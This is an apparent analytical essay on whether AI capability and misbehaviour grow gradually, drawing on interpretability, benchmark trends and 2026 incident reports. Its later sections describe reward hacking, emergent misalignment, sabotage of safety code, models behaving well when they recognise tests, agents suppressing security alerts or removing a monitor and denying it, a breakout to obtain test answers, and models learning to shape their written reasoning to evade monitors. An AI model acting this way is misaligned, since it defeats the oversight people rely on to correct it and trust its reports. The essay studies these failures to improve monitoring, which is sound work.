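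The points between Monday and Tuesday on the circle might represent Monday evening, or uncertainty about the day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested both ideas in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured how much the activations in later layers and the output changed. Both changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between.

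Changing the time in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Weather descriptions such as "very rainy" moved it by a similarly small amount. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push almost at right angles to the circle made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

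When a sentence expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation mostly stayed near the line from the centre of the circle to one of them and moved towards the centre, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

So a geometrically smooth circle can hold seven nearly discrete states, while a graded quantity such as clock time has its own direction in the same layer. The change from one day to the next is steep but continuous, because the network's later layers respond continuously to the activation. However, weekdays are themselves discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Part of the pattern also came from the model having a separate output token for each day's name, and steering at a late layer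 gave a much smoother response.

### Would a list of symbols be readable?

The essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* disputes the assumption, common among people who hope for discrete parts, that a symbolic system is easy to understand. Its example is a causal model in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either can make a pavement wet. The model's calculations never use the words "rain" or "sprinkler", even though those words make it seem transparent. It would work the same with random strings as labels, and the same structure could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep. Checking that a node labelled "tree" represents trees is the same problem as checking what a neuron represents.

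Drew McDermott made a similar complaint about symbolic AI in 1976, calling such hopeful labels "wishful mnemonics". The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's discusses them among the mistakes he identified. *Truly Part of You* quotes his remedy of renaming a symbol such as STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 to see whether the program still looked impressive.

A reviewer of the essay on deep learning agreed with its main point but thought the title too strong, because size matters. A model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one with 5,000, though nobody can read a model with a trillion parameters or one with a quadrillion. This correction seems right. Symbolic systems have usually been readable because they were small and their programmers knew what each symbol was for. A symbolic system with billions of parts inferred from data would have neither advantage.

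The names researchers give to SAE features carry the same risk. Chanin and colleagues' "starts with S" feature had a plausible name, but it did not activate on "short". Even with a complete list of discrete parts, researchers would therefore need to test separately what each part does.

### What each picture predicts for stronger models

Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose point out that this seems to require a unique, objective way to divide the network into features. If thought is symbol-like, researchers might one day use such a list to certify a model, but the certificate would cover only the features on the list. A stronger model that reasoned with new features could make the list obsolete at once, and monitors built on the old features might not raise an alarm.

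If the structure is continuous, nobody should expect a complete list, but readings should worsen gradually. Suppose further training rotates a concept's direction by θ. A monitor that still uses the old direction picks up cos θ of the signal, which is 98% at 10 degrees, 87% at 30 and 50% at 60. Developers who regularly checked the monitor against known examples would see the decline and could fit a new direction. Without those checks, they would not notice the monitor failing, just as they would not notice an outdated list failing.

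*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) presents evidence that reasoning can reorganise with scale. It compared internal activity in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights as they wrote out their reasoning. On legal problems, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. It stayed at 501 for mathematics and hardly changed for science. Anderson calls the legal result a phase transition, but comparing two sizes cannot distinguish a jump from a gradual change, and the models differed in Llama release as well as size.

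### What has happened as models grew

Researchers have applied some methods to much larger models. By mid-2024 they were using SAEs on models with billions of weights, and they have since extracted millions of features. Similar attention patterns and circuits recur across models, so some findings from small networks also apply to larger ones. Barez and colleagues find much weaker evidence that different models share the same internal representations. Researchers therefore usually need to take new measurements on a new model, even where the old method still works.

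Sparse features still give poor coverage of a model's computation. One demanding test uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that replaces some of a model's own computation with sparse features. When researchers did this throughout an 18-layer model, keeping only the original attention layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the replacement match exactly on a chosen prompt, but only by holding the attention patterns fixed and adding corrections for what the features don't explain.

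Training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion weights can also take thousands of GPU-hours, and Barez and colleagues consider the method currently impractical for frontier models. They recommend that researchers report how much of a model they examined, because failing to find a deception circuit is weak evidence that none exists if the search left out most of the model's computation.

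So far, failures of interpretability readings have mostly been partial and uneven, as the gradual picture predicts. Directions that steer a model well on one set of examples often work less well on related tasks. But developers usually notice these failures only if they test for them, because a steering direction that stops working produces no error message.

Changes in architecture disrupt interpretability work more abruptly. Many recent models contain mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks (256 or more in some models). When researchers alter an activation in one layer, later layers may select different subnetworks, which makes the effect of the change hard to trace. The selection is also discontinuous, since a tiny change in an activation can switch a token from one subnetwork to another.

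Stronger models might also make interpretability easier. Researchers have trained language models to describe another model's activations in words, and this usually works better when the interpreter starts as a copy of the model it describes. The practical benefit is uncertain. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, AI agents with tools that read activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents with transcripts alone.

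Researchers could test the two pictures directly by applying one method to a closely spaced series of models and measuring how accurately it detects the same concept in each. A slow decline in accuracy would support the gradual picture, and steady accuracy followed by a collapse would support the threshold picture. But Barez and colleagues warn that sufficiently capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis. A method could then stay accurate on ordinary concepts but lose accuracy on those a model had an incentive to conceal, so the result would depend on which concept was tested.

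## The record of frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. Since 2023, their developers have released new ones every few months. Their history shows how smoothly capability has risen with calendar time, and the histories of other technologies give a rough idea of how smooth such progress usually is.

### How often technologies leap ahead

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the histories of 37 technological trends for abrupt progress. The trends included the span of bridges, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. Katja Grace reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020). The group measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate:

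size in years = (new record − value the old trend predicted) / (old progress per year)

If a record normally rises by 2 units a year and a new record is 50 units above the trend, the leap equals 25 years of progress at the usual rate. AI Impacts called a leap of at least ten years a discontinuity, and one of more than a hundred years a large discontinuity.

Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, produced large leaps that clearly stood out from the earlier trend. Five more produced clear leaps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events beat the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too irregular to show whether this was remarkable. About 32% of the trends had at least one large, clear leap. That is at best an upper limit for technologies in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain such leaps.

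These discontinuities are large departures from a forecast, not discontinuities in the mathematical sense, since any list of records rises in steps. Whether one appears depends on the measure used. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear leap in explosive power per dollar.

### Loss and abilities at OpenAI

In figures OpenAI published in November 2026, pretraining loss falls from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a much more recent model. Pachocki connects these values with particular abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought, which prompted the work on reasoning models. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to the newer model, which began to produce a series of groundbreaking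 results.

Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those values. Commenting on the graph, Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reprints the comment.

The mathematical results are a striking case of an ability arriving abruptly at the frontier, because OpenAI was already testing for it. But only complete proofs count, so earlier models might have been getting closer without any visible success. The lower loss also may not have caused the change, since, as thezvi points out, almost everything about these models was improving at the same time.

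The loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss. It then dropped steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work.

Some of the flat stretch may come from a change in how the models divide text into tokens. Suppose an old model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. A new model that divides the passage into 900 tokens and predicts it equally well has the same total loss, but a loss of 1.01 per token. A real improvement could therefore look like no change. Mowshowitz mentions this concern and notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, though there was little test data.

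Equal drops in loss may also differ in importance. Pachocki notes that nobody knows the floor below which loss cannot fall, and expects smaller improvements near that floor to bring larger gains in intelligence. If the floor were 0.6, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove 21% of the loss above it, while going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44%.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan replied in December 2026 with Anthropic's own loss curve and a comparison between loss and capability. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern:

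| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3. Epoch AI's public index also ranks o3 higher, at 147.1 (90% interval 145.3–148.5) compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5 (134.9–139.4). This difference between the rankings by text prediction and by score is one reason for objections to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based on loss.

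Pretraining loss no longer tracks capability test results because it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, whereas the tests measure whether the finished model can solve a problem, often after writing thousands of tokens. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

The effect can be large on long problems. Suppose a model gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time. If reinforcement learning trains it to correct three quarters of its mistakes, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 12% to 60%, with no change in pretraining loss.

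This is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss perform about equally well, because they compared pretrained models that shared an architecture and training text. Kaplan, too, considers loss an excellent predictor of a model's strength just after pretraining. But predicting what the finished model can do also requires a measure of the later training.

### METR's time horizon

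METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures finished models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects more than a hundred well-specified tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks, it has to rely on estimates.
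3. It gives an AI agent six attempts at each task.
4. It fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people need.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success. It will then complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour. Task length here is the time a human would take, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

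Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives approximate horizons for some well-known models:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every 3.4 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's enlarged set of tasks, similarly estimates that growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year. It predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power, because developers can then no longer scale it up as quickly.

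METR's estimates for the most capable models are very uncertain. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the lower figure is right, the time horizon has doubled every 4.8 months since o1, and if the upper one is right, every 2.1 months. Progress sped up in either case, but at tenfold growth a year, the interval covers more than a year of progress. Noise could therefore make a new model appear far ahead of the trend or right on it.

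The measurements are imprecise because the best models now complete nearly all the tasks. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

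METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas a real project involves other people, unstated requirements and results that are hard to judge. Agents performed substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids the ceiling of any single test by combining many. Its index used nearly 40 benchmarks when Epoch AI introduced it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying method, which resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and assumes that

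score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a new one has a difficulty of 150, both with a = 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 scores 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one. A model with a capability of 150 scores 98% and 50%. The gain is 10 percentage points on the old benchmark and 38 on the new one, but both reflect the same 10-point increase in capability. This lets Epoch compare models from different years that have few tests in common. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

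Anthropic's version of the index includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference note, few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, so scores on the two versions cannot be compared directly.

Epoch's latest trend uses data from 1 September 2026. The table shows some of the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on release. The last column is the difference between each score and Epoch's straight trend line on the release date.

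| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | −0.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | +0.5 |

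Of the 13 models, GPT-5 Pro was the furthest from the line, at a distance of 2.1 points, or about eight weeks of progress. The models are close to the line partly because Epoch fitted it to them. Still, the record is remarkably smooth for a field in which several companies compete with different methods. If the trend continues, the best score at the end of 2026 will be about 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176.

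Nothing on this index comes near a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a leap equal to ten years of progress. But even at the slower rate from before reasoning models, such a leap would take about 64 points, and the record score has risen by only 36 points since GPT-4. In a field that moves this fast, a leap of one year's progress could be very dangerous and would not meet the standard.

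Whether the line is straight also depends on the scale. METR's horizons rise roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but curve steeply upward when plotted in hours. Epoch's scale is built on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve, and a different assumption could bend the line. Stretching the scale smoothly could not create or remove a true jump, but it could make steady progress look like acceleration, or the reverse.

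### When progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each one predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. They added one more result to the early data and repeated the test. This is a fairer comparison than fitting every curve to the full record, because a flexible curve can always be made to fit past results.

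Three of the four measures had accelerated. Overall, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started with a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep. On Epoch's current index, the lines are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. However, the prediction intervals around the lines overlap.

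WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would have been hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

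Smoothly accelerating curves also predicted some of the measures well, so the data do not establish a sudden break. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which looked for a single break, found a 90% acceleration in the best index scores in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon in October 2024. April 2024 was five months before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than a method with one breakpoint assumes.

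The cause is equally hard to isolate. Within a few months, developers started using more reinforcement learning, training models to write out their reasoning, and spending more computing power on each answer. Release dates and scores cannot show how much each change contributed.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, reopened the question of whether AI capability grows continuously. Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year on its own index. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead of the trend. Some observers took this as a sign that AI was starting to speed up its own development.

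Others thought Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, was only about 1 point above the earlier trend line, within the error bars. If Anthropic had found a generally faster way to improve models, one might expect Opus 4.7 to have benefited too. Mythos Preview may have been larger than any model Anthropic had trained before, which would give a one-time gain. But Opus 4.7 was a weaker model and did not set a new record, so its score could not show how fast Anthropic's frontier was moving.

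The two explanations predict different results for later models. If there was a single step, the best models should stay about 5.8 points above the old line. If the slope doubled instead, they should be about 12.6 points above it after another six months. Distinguishing a step from the start of a steeper slope therefore requires results from a series of later models.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models allowed the single-step reading and argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. When METR included them, the estimated acceleration rose from the 1.7 times that Anthropic had reported to 1.9 times. That favours a steeper slope. It does not show that the change began with Mythos Preview, and a step and a steeper slope could both have occurred.

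### METR's finding on Anthropic's pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly estimates that scores on Anthropic's index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR describes this growth as two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff for the assessment.

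METR's overall estimate was an acceleration of about two times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 that accounts for more than statistical error. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight because employees put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

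METR gave several reasons the estimate could be wrong. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

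Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's models gained 13.5 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 23 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. But with so few models, the ratio depends heavily on the end point. If the period ends with Claude Opus 5 in July, which scored slightly lower than Fable 5, the ratio is only 1.3.

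Epoch's line for the whole industry shows no second acceleration up to June 2026. One reason may be that Anthropic was catching up, and a company can speed up in this way without the industry's best score rising any faster. Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and seven months later Fable 5 had the highest score of any released model.

The public record lags behind the models companies have internally. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's loss curve includes unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above the best released one. If Anthropic released only the November model, the public would see one large step where the company had seen three smaller ones. Regulators who rely on released models may therefore infer a threshold from what developers saw as gradual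 improvement.

### Abilities without a date

The record supports the gradual view for general capability. After o1, no record-setting model on Epoch's index beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points, so there was nearly always a slightly weaker model to study. The rate of progress has changed at least once, and probably twice at Anthropic, but those changes amounted to months of progress rather than decades.

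A smooth trend in an overall score is much less informative about any one ability. If a model's score on one of 40 equally weighted tests rose from 0 to 90%, its average would rise by only 2.25 points. Forecasters who follow the field closely still misjudge specific abilities. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR published predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Within weeks, those for software engineering seemed much too conservative.

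For someone worried about a particular dangerous skill, not knowing when it will appear matters more than whether the index rises smoothly. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them yet.

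## Tests of misaligned behaviour and of oversight as models improve

A smooth capability index does not show whether misbehaviour grows smoothly too. Kulveit's tripwires, which test a model for deception throughout training, give useful warning only if misbehaviour grows smoothly and people can trust the test results. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how often models misbehave as they improve, and how often an overseer catches them.

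### Agents that change strategy

In an early experiment of this kind, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) found that the true reward could fall sharply as agents became more capable. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game. The agents were rewarded for something close to what the designers wanted, but not identical to it. The researchers then made the agents more capable, for example by enlarging their networks or training them for longer, and measured both the flawed reward and the true one.

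In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys, but the flawed reward measured average speed. Smaller networks helped cars merge onto a motorway. Networks above a certain size learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that the motorway traffic never slowed down. This raised the average speed, but the waiting cars never finished their journeys. Across tasks, more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and in some tasks the true reward dropped sharply at a particular level of capability.

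A simple model shows how gradual improvement can cause such a drop. Suppose an agent with capability c gets a flawed reward of 10 + c from the intended strategy and 4 + 2c from an exploit. The agent uses whichever strategy gives it more reward, and the exploit is worth −20 to the designers.

| Capability | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward from the intended strategy | 14 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
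| Flawed reward from the exploit | 12 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Flawed reward earned | 14 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| True reward | 14 | 15 | −20 | −20 |

At a capability of 6, the true reward collapses, while the flawed reward, which developers usually watch, keeps rising and only becomes slightly steeper. A real network may mix strategies, which would turn the sudden drop into a steep slope. If developers had already thought of the exploit, they could predict the switch by plotting how far the exploit lags behind the intended strategy, since that gap closes by one point per unit of capability.

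Pan and colleagues found an abrupt change with scale by comparing small, separately trained agents. Their comparison does not show whether a single agent changes abruptly as it trains.

### Narrow training that spreads

Many experiments on that second axis in language models study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. A version trained on the same flawed code, but in examples where the user asked for it for a security class, did not become misaligned.

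Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models with as few as 0.5 billion weights on bad medical advice and other harmful text. To find out when it arises, they restricted fine-tuning to a tiny add-on that pushes a model's activations along a single direction. That direction rotated quickly during a short stretch of training. When the researchers amplified the add-on, misaligned answers appeared during the same stretch.

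*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) found that the change in behaviour came after a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push on the weights. The peak might therefore serve as an internal precursor, like the attention heads Howe used for forecasting, but it would need the same kind of test for false alarms before anyone could rely on it.

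MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a transition in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, its scores on unrelated tests of misalignment rose sharply. In one test, it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but mostly did not become misaligned in other ways.

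This last result is encouraging for the gradual view in one respect, because cheating on programming tasks is fairly easy to measure, and a developer who saw it rising would have a reason to run the other tests. But the sentence that prevented the spread shows that a small change in how training describes a behaviour can make a large difference to what the model learns from it, and a plot against model size or training steps would not show this. Chance also matters, since Schreiber and Goldstein's results for some models differed between random seeds.

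### Better scores and better-recognised tests

Some measures of misbehaviour are falling in the latest models. IT之家 reports the automated misalignment scores that Kaplan cites for four recent Anthropic models, from smallest to largest: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Lower is better, so larger models misbehave less on this measure, and the scores fall without a break. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and they probably differ in more than size.

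Results from other tests are less orderly. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates of reward hacking that the security company Gray Swan measured in 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Such large differences between current models suggest that developers' training choices matter at least as much as capability.

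A newer model can also do better than an older one on one measure of misbehaviour and worse on another. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in simulated security tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra completed an attack on outside parties in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The task did not allow this attack, and the rate fell substantially when the instructions spelled out the limits.

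That second series mixes willingness with skill. If a model attempts an attack in 30% of runs and succeeds in 20% of its attempts, it completes the attack in 6% of runs. A successor that makes attempts equally often but always succeeds would complete it in 30%. Developers who count only completed attacks may therefore see a steep rise in danger even though the inclination was already present in the earlier model. Counting attempts would have given an earlier warning, just as partial credit shows a developing skill earlier.

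The more serious problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which, in 96% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions examined from real use. The models were evidently responding to real differences between tests and ordinary work.

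Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of real situations, and behaves well in the share a of tests that it recognises. The measured rate is then

m × (1 − a)

If m is 2% and a is 50%, the test shows 1%. If the next model has an m of 4% and an a of 80%, the test shows 0.8%, so the score has improved even though real misbehaviour has doubled. Nobody knows whether this is happening to Anthropic's scores, but Kaplan says test awareness makes them harder to interpret.

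GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list, but OpenAI reports that it showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. It performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argues that tests become more misleading over time, so an unchanged score means developers are falling behind. That seems a reasonable default, although it is hard to say how far behind they are falling.

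### The cases that people notice

On the gradual view, people should catch models misbehaving clumsily before any model does so skilfully. There have been many such cases in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes two from October. One agent suppressed automatic security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send messages applied to them. Another removed a safety monitor while copying some code and later wrongly denied removing it. Both considered whether to keep the safeguards and read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI did not rate the incidents as its most severe, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

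Over one weekend, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the models did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

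This is close to what one would expect from Kulveit's table of intermediate systems. Christiano has long argued that change will be gradual, but he doesn't find that reassuring. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He also reports that models sometimes cheat more cleverly when they are penalized for cheating.

The warnings also arrived slowly. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reviews the Hugging Face case and several others from the summer, and finds that each took at least several days to detect, and some took weeks or months. In the tripwire formula, this delay adds to the time during which a model can get worse before anyone acts. At the recent pace of METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that the best models can complete would grow by half during a two-month delay.

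These cases may be early warnings or only the part of the misbehaviour that people notice, but they are certainly a biased sample. AISI used a model to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the results as a lower bound, because the monitor may miss cases. Its most striking example came to light because the model being tested ran code on an outside service and triggered a security alert, so a less conspicuous attempt might have gone unnoticed.

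The number of cases of misbehaviour, including those that monitors miss, can be estimated with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one monitor finds 12 cases, a second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first monitor found 6 of the 10 cases on the second's list, so if the two work independently, its success rate is about 60%. The true total is then about 12/0.6 = 20, of which the two monitors together have found 16. But the estimate will be too low if some cases are so well hidden that neither monitor could find them. Two monitors from the same family of models may well miss the same cases.

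The visible cases are strong evidence that there is a stage at which models deceive clumsily, but they cannot show that no current models deceive skilfully. The most capable models still get caught doing things that a careful schemer would avoid, such as setting off alarms, which is evidence against a large hidden population of skilled deceivers. This evidence becomes weaker as models get better at recognising when someone is watching.

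### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second model reads the reasoning a model writes out and can raise an alarm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular AI system misbehaving, whether they look at its actions, its written reasoning or both.

The written reasoning has never been a full record of how a model reaches its answer. Exame recounts an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers added hints to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The reasoning was still informative, as OpenAI found in an earlier set of evaluations. Monitors did far better with it than with actions and final answers alone, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

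OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two abilities that could undermine chain-of-thought monitoring: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling the form of that reasoning when instructed to, for example by avoiding a certain word. The first improves as pretraining loss falls and with some architectural changes. The second can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on model-generated text. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

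Control over written reasoning has risen very quickly. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives the results of an OpenAI study that included 13 models, none of which followed such instructions more than about 15.4% of the time. On the same set of tasks, with reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Financial Express reports these results for three successive OpenAI models:

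| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
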